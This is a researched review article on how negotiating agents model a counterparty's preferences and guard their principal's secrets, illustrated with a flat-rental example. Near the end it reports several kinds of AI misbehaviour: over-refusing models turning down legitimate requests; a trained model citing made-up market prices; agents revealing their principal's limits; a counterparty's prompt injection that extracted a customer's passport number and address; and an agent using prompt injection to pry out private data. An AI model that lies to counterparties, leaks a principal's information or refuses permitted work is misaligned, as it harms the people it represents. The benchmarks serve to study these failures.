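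The agent can use the probabilities to choose its own offers. Hindriks and Tykhonov's agents compared deals that were about equally good for their own side and proposed the one with the highest expected utility for the counterparty. When no such deal improved on the last one for the counterparty, they lowered their target slightly.

Suppose the tenant's agent is looking for a deal worth 0.75 to 0.8 to the tenant. It could propose a rent of 1,000 with a 24-month lease or 1,100 with a 6-month lease, both starting on the 1st. A rent-focused landlord would value both offers at 0.4, but a lease-focused one would value the 24-month offer at 0.7 and the 6-month offer at 0.25. The 24-month offer is therefore the better choice even if the agent is only slightly inclined to think the landlord is lease-focused.

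### Making the Bayesian method practical

The number of hypotheses grows very quickly with the number of issues. With n issues and m possible patterns of option values for each, there are n! × mⁿ hypotheses. Ten issues with five patterns each give about 35 trillion, far too many to update after every offer.

Hindriks and Tykhonov's solution is to learn each part separately. For each issue, the agent keeps one set of probabilities over possible weights (0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1) and another over possible patterns of option values. Ten issues then require only 160 hypotheses. When the agent updates one part, it uses its current average estimates for the rest.

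For example, suppose the agent is updating its estimate of the landlord's weight on the lease after the offer of 1,000 for 24 months from the 1st. The rent adds nothing to the offer's utility, because 1,000 is the landlord's least favourite rent. If the agent estimates the weight on the date at 0.1, the offer's utility is 0.1 plus the weight on the lease. The lease weight that best fits a target utility of 0.8 is then about 0.7. But if the agent estimates the date's weight at a third, the best fit is about 0.47. One bad estimate can therefore distort the others. The agent should also calculate all the updates from the old estimates before replacing any of them, or the result will depend on which issue it updates first.

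Baarslag and colleagues report that several agents in the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition used this version.

### Counting what changes

A frequency model counts how often the counterparty changes each issue and how often each option appears in its offers. It treats issues that rarely change as important and common options as preferred. It doesn't need a list of hypotheses or an assumed rate of concession. It also takes very little computation, so it suits negotiations with many possible deals.

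Suppose the landlord makes four offers, all starting on the 1st: 1,200 for 24 months, 1,100 for 24 months, 1,000 for 24 months, and 1,100 for 12 months. A simple frequency model might start with equal weights, add 0.1 to an issue each time it stays the same from one offer to the next, and finally rescale the weights so that they add up to 1. The result would be:

| Issue | Times changed | Estimated weight | Landlord's true weight |
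|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | 3 | 0.22 | 0.3 |
| Lease | 1 | 0.36 | 0.6 |
| Move-in date | 0 | 0.42 | 0.1 |

The model correctly ranks the lease above rent, but it wrongly ranks the date as the most important issue. The landlord never changed the date because the tenant also wants the 1st, so changing it would have hurt both sides. The model is less accurate than assuming equal weights, since the straight-line distance from its estimated weights to the true weights is 0.41, compared with 0.36 for equal weights.

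This could hurt the tenant. The agent would estimate that the tenant's ideal contract (1,000 for 6 months from the 1st) is worth 0.42 to the landlord, when it is really worth 0.1. Even if the agent knew the landlord's reservation value of 0.35, it would expect the landlord to accept that contract and could waste many rounds proposing it.

The option counts are also misleading in this example. The landlord offered 1,100 twice and the other two rents once each, so 1,100 looks like the landlord's favourite rent. With hundreds of offers, such accidents would matter less, but the date would still be the same in every offer.

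Tunalı, Aydoğan and Sanchez-Anguix proposed an improved version in *Rethinking Frequency Opponent Modeling in Automated Negotiation* (2017). Their model groups offers into windows and compares how often each option appears in consecutive windows, rather than comparing each offer with the previous one. It raises the weight of an unchanged issue only if the counterparty seems to have conceded on another issue.

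Comparing windows of offers helps when a counterparty switches between equally good offers. With a start on the 1st, the landlord values a rent of 1,000 for 24 months and a rent of 1,200 for 12 months equally, at 0.7. If the landlord alternates between them, rent and lease length change every time, so a simple frequency model keeps raising the weight on the date. Each window contains the same mixture of offers, so the windowed model leaves the weights alone. The weight on the date can still rise once the landlord makes a real concession on rent, so windows reduce the problem with issues that both sides agree on but don't solve it. The tenant's agent could also give less importance to an unchanged date when it has always asked for that date itself.

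Some methods measure how far the counterparty moves on each issue, rather than how often. Others also use refusals. If the landlord offers 1,100 for 24 months but refuses 1,100 for 12 months with the same start date, the length of the lease must matter to them. Baarslag and colleagues describe a method that uses such refusals to narrow down the offers a counterparty might accept.

### Do these models lead to better deals?

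Hindriks and Tykhonov compared their Bayesian agents with two others, all negotiating against the same counterparty. The Trade-off agent proposed deals similar to the counterparty's last offer, using public knowledge about which options are alike, but assumed that every issue mattered equally to the other side. The ABMP agent considered only its own preferences and conceded. In a negotiation over four issues with 810,000 possible deals, the results were:

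| Agent | Its own utility | Counterparty's utility |
|---|---|---|
| ABMP | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Trade-off | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Bayesian, with or without prior knowledge of the issues | 0.83 | 0.76 |

The Bayesian agents got much better deals for both sides than ABMP did. In another test, an employee and an employer negotiated over a job. They wanted the same thing on one of the five issues, as the tenant and landlord do on the date. Only the Bayesian agents reached a nearly Pareto-efficient deal.

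The advantage was smaller in a negotiation with ten issues and about seven million possible deals, where the agents used the faster approximation. The Bayesian agents still got the best final agreement, but before that they performed about as well as the Trade-off agent. Without prior knowledge, the Bayesian agent also made some offers that were clearly worse for both sides than its earlier ones. These tests measured the deals but not the accuracy of the estimated preferences, which was left for later work.

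The same likelihood formula is still in use. In *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) had six agents built on GPT-4.1, now an old model, negotiate over a sports facility. Only three of the 720 possible deals were acceptable to all six sides. Without an explicit model of the others' preferences, the agents reached full agreement in 37% of 500 runs. The rate rose to 45% when the leading party used a Bayesian model based on offers, to 56% when everyone did, and to 62% when the models also used what the agents said. The leading party's estimates were much better for some counterparties than for others, with a typical error of 11 points for the mayor and 18 for the environmental side.

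But a negotiator can do well without modelling preferences. Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues, in *Measuring the Performance of Online Opponent Models in Automated Bilateral Negotiation*, note that the top three agents in the 2010 and 2011 competitions didn't model the other side, yet beat agents that did. They suggest this may be because a poor model can lead an agent to make offers the other side dislikes, and a slow one leaves less time to try different offers before the deadline.

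Frequency models are less likely to have the second problem, and Tunalı and colleagues say they have outperformed more complex methods, including Bayesian ones. It is hard to rank the methods more precisely because, according to a survey by Baarslag and colleagues, most researchers tested their models in their own settings against their own baselines, which makes a fair comparison impossible in most cases. Drawing partly on a comparison they published in 2013, Baarslag and colleagues recommend judging estimated weights by their distance from the true ones, and a complete preference model by how well it ranks possible deals or how closely its utilities correlate with the true ones.

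Competition results can't fill this gap, because an agent's performance depends on more than its model of the counterparty. Shymanski (2025) describes ChargingBoul, an agent that came second for individual utility in the 2022 competition, with an average of 0.724, 0.001 behind the winner. ChargingBoul uses a frequency model to estimate the counterparty's preferences, but it also classifies the counterparty's strategy after each negotiation so that it can adapt if they meet again.

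ChargingBoul splits the offers it received into an earlier and a later half. If the later half contains more distinct offers, it adds one to a score and repeats the process on that half. A score of 5 or more means the counterparty probably repeated itself for most of the negotiation and started making new offers only near the end. ChargingBoul then plans to concede just as late next time. If the score is lower, it does the same calculation using how much the offers are worth to it on average, which separates counterparties that concede from those that hardly do.

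This method needs repeated negotiations, so it wouldn't help much with a landlord the tenant meets once. It also may not have been essential to ChargingBoul's success. In an unofficial rerun of the tournament, ChargingBoul came first with an average of 0.742, and it also came first when the agents ran without their learning mechanisms. In a later test by other researchers, it came tenth, averaging 0.62. Shymanski doesn't report how accurate ChargingBoul's preference model was.

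### What can go wrong?

A human landlord may not make enough offers for an agent to estimate accurately what the landlord wants. Software agents can exchange thousands of offers in under a minute, but Baarslag and colleagues say that people may exchange as few as ten. Zeng and Sycara point out that a negotiation can end long before the agent's estimates become accurate. An agent can start with better estimates if it has records of earlier negotiations with similar people.

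The Bayesian method can also become too confident because it treats every offer as fresh evidence. If the landlord offers 1,000 for 24 months again in round 5, the probability that they are lease-focused rises from 87% to 97%, even though they may just have been waiting for a better reply.

An unusual pattern of concession can mislead the agent even more. Suppose the landlord is rent-focused but needs to fill the flat quickly, so their target has fallen to 0.4 by round 4. The offer of 1,000 for 24 months is worth 0.4 to them. An agent that assumes a target of 0.8 will be 87% sure that they are lease-focused, whereas an agent that knew the true target would put the probability at 25%. Frequency models assume less about the rate of concession, but they still assume that the counterparty changes unimportant issues more often than important ones. One competition agent in Baarslag and colleagues'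 comparison of models picks its first offer at random, which would mislead any method that treats the opening offer as the counterparty's favourite.

A counterparty can also mislead the agent on purpose. In round 4, a rent-focused landlord could offer 1,000 for 24 months from the 15th, expecting the tenant to refuse. The deal is worth 0.5 to the tenant, less than walking away, so the agent refuses. But with a target of 0.8 and a spread of 0.2, the offer makes the agent 93% sure that the landlord is lease-focused. The landlord can then present a 12-month lease as a sacrifice and ask for a rent of 1,100 in return. This middle deal is worth 0.55 to a rent-focused landlord, while the low-rent deal is worth 0.4.

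However, the landlord takes a risk by bluffing with an offer, because the tenant might accept it. The fake offer is worth 0.3 to the landlord, less than their reservation value of 0.35. A landlord who merely says they care about a long lease risks less, so such statements are weaker evidence than offers.

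## How well do language models read the other side, and do they use what they read?

Language models can talk as well as exchange offers, and one sentence can settle what offers leave unclear. A landlord who asks for the 1st in every offer might care a lot about the date or just want the same date as the tenant. If they say "the 1st suits me too", the agent can stop guessing. A landlord might also explain that they want a long lease because finding new tenants is a lot of work. The agent could then offer a longer notice period, an option that trading offers on rent and lease length would not have suggested.

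But what people say in a negotiation may be false. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) cites economic models in which buyers understate what they would pay and sellers overstate what they need. In another model, people with conflicting interests can credibly share the broad outlines of what they know, but not the details. A tenant's agent might therefore believe a landlord who says they prefer long leases, but doubt one who says they need at least 24 months.

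### Do agents work out what the other side wants?

In *Mind or Message?*, Li and colleagues ran 160 negotiations over job offers and supplier contracts. Each negotiation covered five issues. Two mattered much more to one side than to the other, so the sides could trade them. The sides had opposing interests on the third issue, and the fourth hardly mattered to either. Both sides wanted the same thing on the fifth, the compatible issue. In half of the negotiations, the agents were allowed to misrepresent their priorities.

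The agents reached a deal 96.2% of the time, usually in about six turns. The researchers compared these deals with the average of all the deals that both sides would have accepted:

| | Agents' deals | Random acceptable deal |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto-efficient | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Best option for both sides on the compatible issue | 23.4% | 24.8% |
| Available joint value lost | 20.5% | 24.1% |

Only the difference in lost value was statistically significant. With 3,125 possible deals, a deal can miss Pareto efficiency by a tiny margin, but these deals lost a fifth of the available value, and 76.6% missed the best option on the one issue where nobody had to give anything up. Deception wasn't the main reason, since agents that had to be honest still lost 19.5%, compared with 21.6% for those that could mislead, a difference that could be due to chance.

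Li and colleagues then gave the transcripts to a single model and asked what the counterparty wanted. Answering from a negotiator's position, it named the counterparty's top priority 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. It recognised the compatible issue only 36.9% of the time. Its stated confidence averaged 0.54 when it was right about the top priority and 0.52 when it was wrong, so an agent couldn't use that confidence to decide when it needed more evidence.

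The model was better at predicting what the counterparty believed about the model's own side. Its predictions were right 72.5% of the time, even though the counterparty's beliefs were correct only 51.2% of the time. The researchers think this is because both sides draw on the same conversation, which shows what each has said but is a poor guide to what each privately wants.

### Projecting one's own priorities

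To see what was distorting these judgements, Li and colleagues had the model read the same transcripts as an outsider with its own interests in such deals, and changed only its payoffs. The model named the counterparty's top priority 66.6% of the time when its payoffs matched the counterparty's, but 51.6% of the time when they were opposed to the counterparty's. The evidence about the counterparty was identical, so the answers should have been too. The model was partly projecting its own priorities onto the counterparty, which improved its accuracy only when the two sets of priorities matched.

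Other changes mattered less. Rewriting the counterparty's messages in an assertive tone instead of an accommodating one raised accuracy from 47.2% to 52.5%. Describing the counterparty as senior or junior did not change accuracy on the top priority, although the model's estimates of the reservation value were slightly higher for a senior counterparty.

Projection could keep the tenant's agent from finding the best deal. Suppose the agent knows that the landlord wants a high rent and a long lease, but assumes that the landlord weighs each issue the same way the tenant does.

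| Deal | Tenant's utility | Landlord's actual utility | Landlord's utility as the agent sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rent | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Middle | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Short-lease | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The agent ranks the deals in exactly the wrong order for the landlord. Its figures for the two sides also add up to 1.3 for every deal. On those figures, the tenant can gain only at the landlord's expense, so the agent has no reason to look for a trade between rent and lease length.

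People make similar mistakes. In *Social perception in negotiation*, Thompson and Hastie (1990) found that many negotiators didn't realise when their interests were completely compatible with the other side's. This error appeared to be unrelated to the separate error of treating a negotiation as a fixed sum to divide. Negotiators who learned the other side's interests early earned more than those who learned them late.

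Projection probably doesn't explain why the language models missed the compatible issue. An agent that assumes the counterparty wants what it wants should find such an issue easily. In the test with changed payoffs, the model recognised the compatible issue about equally often in both cases (34.1% and 35.3%).

*Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making* (Thompson and Hrebec, 1996) reviewed 32 experiments with human negotiators. According to Yang and Nyarko, people in these experiments failed to act on a shared preference in about one in five agreements. The agents did much worse, failing in three in four, but the tasks were different. Li and colleagues don't name the models they tested, so it's hard to say whether current ones would do better.

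### What if the agent already knows?

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents negotiate well once they are told what the other side wants. The agents negotiated a car sale with ten contract terms, including the price, delivery date, model and warranty. Some agents received a ranked list of the other side's priorities, with advice on how to exploit them. The researchers ran 100 negotiations in each condition with Qwen3-235B, then repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1. Both models date from 2025 and are now old.

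These are the results for Qwen3-235B, on a scale where 0 is as good as walking away and 1 is ideal:

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer gained 0.069 and the seller lost 0.044. The seller's loss is small enough that it could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the information helped the seller. With DeepSeek-R1, the buyer gained 0.070 and the seller lost 0.016. Information increased the two sides' total utility, but the gains didn't reliably go to the side that had it.

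The agents had paid attention to the list. Cosentino and colleagues used another model to extract the agents' beliefs about the counterparty from their written reasoning. By the middle of the negotiation, more than 70% of informed buyers' beliefs correctly identified one of the seller's five most important preferences and its direction.

The researchers then measured what agents did with these beliefs. Each time an agent revised its offer, they calculated its concession, c, and its own gain, g:

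c = Σ max(0, d_f Δ_f)

g = (1/K) Σ sign(θₖ) Δₖ

Here Δ is the change in a term of the offer, on a scale from 0 to 1. For each term f that the agent mentioned when reasoning about the counterparty, d_f is +1 if the agent thought the counterparty wanted more and −1 if it thought they wanted less. Concession adds up the moves towards what the agent thinks the counterparty wants. Own gain is the average movement in the agent's favour across its K most important terms, where θₖ is the agent's weight on each term.

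Suppose the tenant's agent has offered a rent of 1,100 for 12 months from the 1st, which is worth 0.65 to the tenant. The agent then learns that the landlord cares most about a long lease. The table shows two ways the agent could use this, with own gain measured on the tenant's two most important issues, the rent and the start date.

| New offer, from the 1st | Concession | Own gain | Tenant's utility | Landlord's utility |
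|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 for 24 months | 0.5 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 for 24 months | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Both offers give the landlord the longer lease, but the tenant's agent asks for something in return only in the second. The first is worth no more to the tenant than walking away, so an agent that makes the first offer because it knows what the landlord wants does worse than if it hadn't known.

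The car agents often did something similar. When they conceded, their own gain was usually near zero or negative. If only one side had information, that side generally got the least in return for its concessions. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service packages, buyers got their way 63% to 91% of the time. Sellers who conceded on the model or interior did not get a noticeably higher price. The final price depended much more on the first price either side proposed than on how much either side cared about price.

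The prompt may have encouraged some of this, because it included the line "Making a deal is important!" But buyers running on Qwen received the same instruction and tended to resist what the seller wanted.

Cosentino and colleagues also had agents plan a trade before every offer by naming a concession, a demand in return, and a package that combined them. Each plan covered only the next offer, not what to do after the reply. Among informed agents, the share of negotiations without a deal rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals were no closer to Pareto efficiency. In one example, the buyer proposed a 15% down payment in exchange for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller then offered to include accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000. Each proposal made sense alone, but the seller's undid the buyer's instead of building on it.

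### Can better methods help?

One approach is to let a language model interpret what people say while a separate program keeps track of beliefs. Konishi and colleagues had GPT-4.1 turn each message into a simple signal, such as a preference for one issue. They assumed that the chance of someone stressing an issue equals its share of their total weight, and combined this with the evidence from offers:

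P(h | d, z) ∝ P(d | h) × P(z | h) × P(h)

Here h is a hypothesis about the counterparty's preferences, d is the offer and z is the signal. In the flat example, the landlord's offer of 1,000 for 24 months made the agent 87% sure that the landlord was lease-focused. Suppose the landlord adds that the lease matters most. A lease-focused landlord puts a weight of 0.6 on the lease and a rent-focused one puts 0.3, so the method treats the lease-focused landlord as twice as likely to say this, and the probability rises to 93%. But the method assumes that people are truthful. If a rent-focused landlord who was bluffing would be just as likely to say it, the probability should stay at 87%.

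The next table compares methods in their six-party negotiation over a sports facility. The agreement rates are from runs in which every party used the same method, and the errors are in the leading party's estimates.

| Method | Agreement among all six | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| No explicit estimates | 37% | – |
| GPT-4.1 estimates preferences directly | 32% | 163 |
| Bayesian model of offers | 56% | 189 |
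| Bayesian model of offers and messages | 62% | 159 |

GPT-4.1's direct estimates were almost as accurate on average as the best method's, but they led to the fewest agreements. Konishi and colleagues suggest that their method did better because its errors were spread more evenly across the parties. The table also makes the benefit of reading messages look more certain than it is. When only the leading party used a Bayesian model, adding messages raised the agreement rate from 45% to 46%, an increase within the margin of error.

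Agents can also settle before they have learned anything. In *PrefBench* (Lei, 2026), language models sold packages of car options to simulated buyers without knowing how much each buyer would pay. Each model had up to five rounds per sale and faced the same 7,500 buyers.

| Seller | Sales completed | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Simple concession rule | 72.7% | $14,774 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 99.0% | $6,749 |
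| Random offers | 57.7% | $6,572 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 99.9% | $5,980 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | $4,514 |

The three models, all from 2026, finished almost every negotiation in the first round because they asked such low prices. The concession rule started at about 2.2 times the list price of the options and gradually came down. It earned more than twice as much as any of the models without estimating what each buyer would pay. Its starting price may happen to suit these simulated buyers, but the models never tested a high price. A longer prompt cut DeepSeek V4 Flash's average profit to $4,143. Lei had turned off the models' reasoning, but a stronger DeepSeek model with reasoning on also settled in the first round in a trial of 100 sales.

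Training seems to help with this. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) present SocialRL, which rewards a model for how good the final deal is for its principal. They trained versions of a small, four-billion-parameter model on six tasks, including dividing items, haggling over prices and arranging meetings. Its average score rose from 0.39 to 0.62, about the same as GPT-5.2's 0.61 but below GPT-5.5's 0.71. In one sale with a list price of $275, the untrained buyer opened at $209 and paid the full price, while the trained buyer opened at $150 and paid $190. Some of the trained model's tactics were undesirable, such as citing market prices it had made up.

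Hua and colleagues also tested whether the model would bargain better if it explicitly inferred the counterparty's preferences, chose a move and predicted the response. Prompting alone lowered its average score on four tasks from 0.454 to 0.353. Training it on examples written by GPT-5.2 raised the score to 0.546 when the examples included this reasoning and to 0.500 when they showed only the moves.

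Versions that were better at predicting the counterparty's next move tended to get better deals, but versions that were better at inferring preferences did not. This is only a correlation, but it makes sense, because the tenant's agent may know that the landlord wants a long lease and still have to judge whether the landlord would accept a rent of 1,000 in exchange for one.

### Is the weak point reading or using?

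*Mind or Message?* suggests that agents read the counterparty badly, while the car experiment suggests that they read well enough but don't use what they know. Both can be true, because the agents in the first study had to infer priorities that many of the car agents received in writing. Even in the first study, agents lost almost as much value in the half of negotiations where their partner models were more accurate (20.0%) as in the other half (21.3%), though they got the compatible issue right more often (in 26.7% of deals, compared with 18.8%).

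Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERMS-Bench*, separated the two problems and tested newer models, though even stronger ones have appeared since. Thirteen models haggled over a price with a simulated counterparty whose reservation price, urgency and bargaining style they had to infer. In some tests, the model received the exact probabilities that a perfect Bayesian reasoner would have reached from the same evidence. In others, it received the truth. The researchers used these tests to divide up the gap between a model's normal result and that of a computed reference strategy:

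U* − U_base = (U_post − U_base) + (U_reveal − U_post) + (U* − U_reveal)

U* is the reference strategy's average utility. The other terms are the model's average utility when it bargains normally (base), is given the exact probabilities (post) or is given the truth (reveal).

| Model | Share of gap closed by exact probabilities | Further share closed by the truth | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
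| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |

GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, bargained badly even when it knew the truth about the other side. The stronger models could use the truth, and Claude Opus 4.7 beat the reference strategy with it. But they gained much less from accurate probabilities, so they seem to struggle mainly with acting well while unsure. That is a problem for a tenant's agent, which will rarely be certain what the landlord wants.

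Better beliefs didn't guarantee better deals in normal bargaining either. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs of the thirteen models, but captured only 60% of the available surplus, compared with 69% for Claude Opus 4.6. All thirteen did slightly worse when the counterparty's messages gave real clues to its bargaining style than when they gave few. Zhang and colleagues found that models conceded too much when the counterparty's tone was friendly and coped badly with pressure.

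More capable models avoid some expensive mistakes. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations in which the buyer knew the demand for a product and the seller didn't. Leaving aside the cost of delay, the strongest models captured 98.9% of the available value and the weakest captured 91.0%. The weakest accepted deals that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest never did. But greater ability didn't always bring a larger share. Alibaba's strongest Qwen model kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to other companies' models. The prompt also gave the agents the payoff formulas, which made their task easier.

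Language models seem to use preferences better when they don't have to bargain. Yang and Nyarko had GPT-4.1 privately interview pairs of people who had just agreed on the sale of a fictional web domain, then propose a revised deal. Both sides accepted it 87% of the time. The revisions rarely changed the price and mostly added terms the two sides had overlooked.

For the flat, this suggests using a language model to interpret the landlord's messages and an ordinary program to track the probabilities and score all 18 contracts. When the landlord's preferences are uncertain, the program could average over the possibilities, as Hindriks and Tykhonov's agents did. The language model then wouldn't have to work out how a 70% chance that the landlord cares most about the lease should affect the next offer.

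## How can an agent keep its principal's preferences from being used against them?

The landlord's side can study the tenant too, and much of what the tenant's agent has learned would be useful to them. But if the agent reveals nothing, the two sides may never find deals that suit both.

Suppose the agent reveals only that the tenant cares more about the rent than the length of the lease. The landlord, who cares more about the length, can offer the low-rent deal, which is worth 0.8 to the tenant and 0.7 to the landlord. But a landlord who knows the tenant's weights, and that the tenant will accept anything worth at least 0.55, can insist on a rent of 1,100 for 24 months, starting on the 1st. The tenant then gets 0.55, no more than from walking away, and the landlord gets 0.85.

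The agent should therefore guard the reservation value more closely than the priorities, but revealing priorities can also hurt the tenant. Both sides want a start on the 1st, but the landlord could hide its own preference and offer a choice between 1,000 a month from the 15th and 1,100 a month from the 1st, both for 24 months. The tenant would choose the second, worth 0.55 instead of 0.5, and pay an extra 100 a month for a date the landlord wanted anyway.

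Liu measured how much a principal loses when its agent reveals its limit, or reservation value. A simple rule-based agent captured an average of 70% of the gain available to its principal, but none when Liu added one sentence to its messages that revealed the limit. Two language models lost about 30% of the available gain from the same disclosure, counting only negotiations that ended in a deal both with and without it. These losses are close to a worst case, because Liu programmed the counterparty to offer exactly the revealed limit and never change its offer, whereas language models often fail to exploit a limit they have learned.

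### Why no procedure makes honesty safe

If only the rent is left to settle, the two agents could report their limits to a neutral program and let it set the amount. Suppose the lowest rent the landlord would take and the highest the tenant would pay are each equally likely to be anywhere from 1,000 to 1,200, and each side knows only its own limit. If the tenant's reported limit is at least as high as the landlord's, the program sets the rent halfway between them.

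A tenant who honestly reports a limit of 1,160 a month to an honest landlord gets a deal 80% of the time and saves an average of 32 a month relative to that limit, counting no deal as zero. If the tenant reports about 1,107 instead, the chance of a deal falls to 53%, but the average saving rises to 43. The landlord has the same reason to exaggerate.

*Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) works out what happens when both sides misreport their limits. In one equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its approach, the tenant with a limit of 1,160 reports 1,123, and a landlord who would take 1,120 reports 1,130. They get no deal, although any rent from 1,120 to 1,160 would have suited both.

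Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) that a better procedure can't solve this problem. They considered a buyer and a seller of a single item who each know only what it is worth to themselves, when it is uncertain whether a trade would benefit both. If the two values are independent and can fall anywhere in overlapping ranges, no procedure can meet all four of these conditions:

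- Each side does best by being honest, as long as the other side is honest.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- Nobody else puts in money.
- The two sides trade whenever the item is worth more to the buyer than to the seller.

In the rent example, no procedure that meets the second and third conditions can achieve more than about 84% of the possible gain. Splitting the difference reaches that maximum in Chatterjee and Samuelson's equilibrium, where the deals that fail are those in which the two sides' limits are less than 50 apart.

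An agent that withholds its principal's limit may therefore be doing its job well, and some deals that would benefit both sides will fail even between rational agents. But the theorem doesn't apply when both sides already know that a deal is possible. If both know that the tenant would pay 1,100 and the landlord would take it, they can agree on 1,100 without revealing anything else. The original theorem also covers only a single item and its price, whereas the tenant and landlord can gain by trading rent against lease length.

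### Leaks that nobody states

An agent can reveal its principal's spending limit without mentioning it. In *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026), AI agents shopped for wireless headphones from an AI seller offering five models priced from $50 to $400. Some agents received no budget, only one of six descriptions of a shopper, ranging from a graduate student to a serious audiophile. The researchers wrote these descriptions to suggest that the shopper would pay at most $50, $100, $150, $200, $300 or $500. Other agents received one of those figures as a secret budget and no description. After each of the 720 conversations, another agent read the transcript and estimated the most the buyer would pay.

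The slope in the table shows how much the average estimate rose for each extra dollar the shopper was willing to pay. A slope of 0 would mean the conversation revealed nothing about that amount.

| Test | Slope | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Description, no budget | 1.00 | $48 |
| Description without words about money | 0.85 | $58 |
| Original description, personal details deleted from the transcript | 0.93 | $50 |
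| Secret budget, no description | 0.21 | $92 |

Always guessing $175 would give an average error of $117, so the secret budgets leaked little. The descriptions leaked much more, mostly through how the agents shopped. The student's agent wondered whether better headphones were worth another $40. The audiophile's agent asked technical questions and didn't object to a $400 price.

When the researchers deleted prices from the transcripts, the estimates became far too high, reaching an average of $1,390 for the audiophile. They still ranked the six shoppers correctly. A real seller would avoid these overestimates because it knows its own prices.

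The shoppers in the study were invented, so it shows only that a seller can infer the budget a description suggests. A seller might underestimate the budget of a real student with rich parents. The estimates were sometimes wrong for the invented shoppers too. Three of them were meant to have a limit of $300, but the estimates averaged $290 for one, an investment analyst, and $480 for another, an audio engineer. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, played every role, and the study didn't test whether sellers could use the estimates to charge more.

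Telling the agent to keep a secret wouldn't stop this kind of leak, because the agent still shops as the person it represents would. Alavi and Nozari suggest changing how people delegate instead, by using an intermediary that makes shoppers anonymous, rotating the profiles that agents use, or pooling information across consumers. All three give up some personalisation.

The tenant could also split the job between two programs. One would hold the weights and the reservation value, and the other, the agent that talks to the landlord, would receive only the next offer and any reasons it may share. That agent would have less to reveal, but it would be worse at answering unexpected questions, and the landlord could still learn something from the offers.

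### The duties of a human agent

People trust lawyers and brokers with their secrets, so the law gives such agents duties. Liu turns five of these duties into automatic checks in SovereignNegotiation-Bench, drawing them from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of American law by the American Law Institute.

| Duty | What the benchmark checks |
|---|---|
| Loyalty | The agent never accepts a deal worse than the principal's current reservation value |
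| Obedience | It asks before taking a step beyond its authority |
| Confidentiality | It doesn't reveal the principal's limit, weaknesses or sensitive facts |
| Candour | It doesn't misstate the counterparty's offer when asking for approval |
| Diligence | It takes the matter further when a company refuses to move |

The benchmark has 252 situations, such as refunds, medical bills and rental deposits, and the counterparty tries seven tactics in each. A negotiation counts as a faithful success if the agent reaches the right outcome, which is sometimes to walk away, without breaching loyalty, obedience or confidentiality.

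The 17 open-weight models that Liu tested achieved this in 6% to 75% of negotiations. A rule-based agent achieved it in 92%, though Liu wrote that agent knowing how the scenarios were made. At least one breach occurred in 48% of the agreements the models reached, so a high rate of deals doesn't show that an agent is representing its principal properly.

Most models were better at respecting the limit than at keeping it secret, as these five show:

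| Model | Faithful success | Revealed the limit | Accepted a deal worse than the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 75% | 2% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 50% | 33% | 5% |
| Granite-4.2-30B | 40% | 48% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38% | 18% | 3% |
| Nemotron-3.5-30B-A3B | 6% | 80% | 3% |

Even the best model made expensive slips. In one billing dispute, the company offered a credit of $140. The agent asked for $165 but threatened a formal complaint unless the company settled "at or above $145", and it got exactly $145.

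The most effective tactic was prompt injection, in which the counterparty hides an instruction to the agent in its message. It lowered faithful success by 12 percentage points compared with a cooperative counterparty. In one case, the counterparty faked a compliance check to ask for the customer's passport number and home address, and Gemma-4-12B supplied both. False deadlines and invented legal limits made almost no difference on average. Agents can also come up with prompt injection themselves. In a study by Michelle Vaccaro of more than 180,000 negotiations between agents, one agent used it to try to get private information out of another, according to the Swedish news article *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026).

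Liu tested a few remedies on one model, Qwen3.5-9B. Adding a checklist of duties to the prompt made no significant difference. Code that blocked unauthorised steps prevented nearly all unauthorised agreements, but it didn't check the agent's messages, so the agent revealed as much in them as before. The study didn't include the strongest models, which may well do better.

### Leaking less without refusing more

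An agent that refuses to say anything never leaks but isn't much use, so PrincipalBench, the benchmark by Li and Shi, includes ordinary requests that the agent should carry out, such as summarising the principal's own notes. It also covers leaks that involve no number, such as saying that a seller "seems pretty motivated", which weakens the seller's position. Another kind of leak can occur when an agent drafts an advertisement and includes the lowest price the seller would take.

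Of the 13 models tested, nine failed in fewer than 20% of runs, one failed somewhat more often, and three failed in more than half, though those three rarely leaked anything.

| Group | Leaked | Refused a legitimate request |
|---|---|---|
| Nine selective models | 12% | 14% |
| Three over-refusing models | 3% | 67% |

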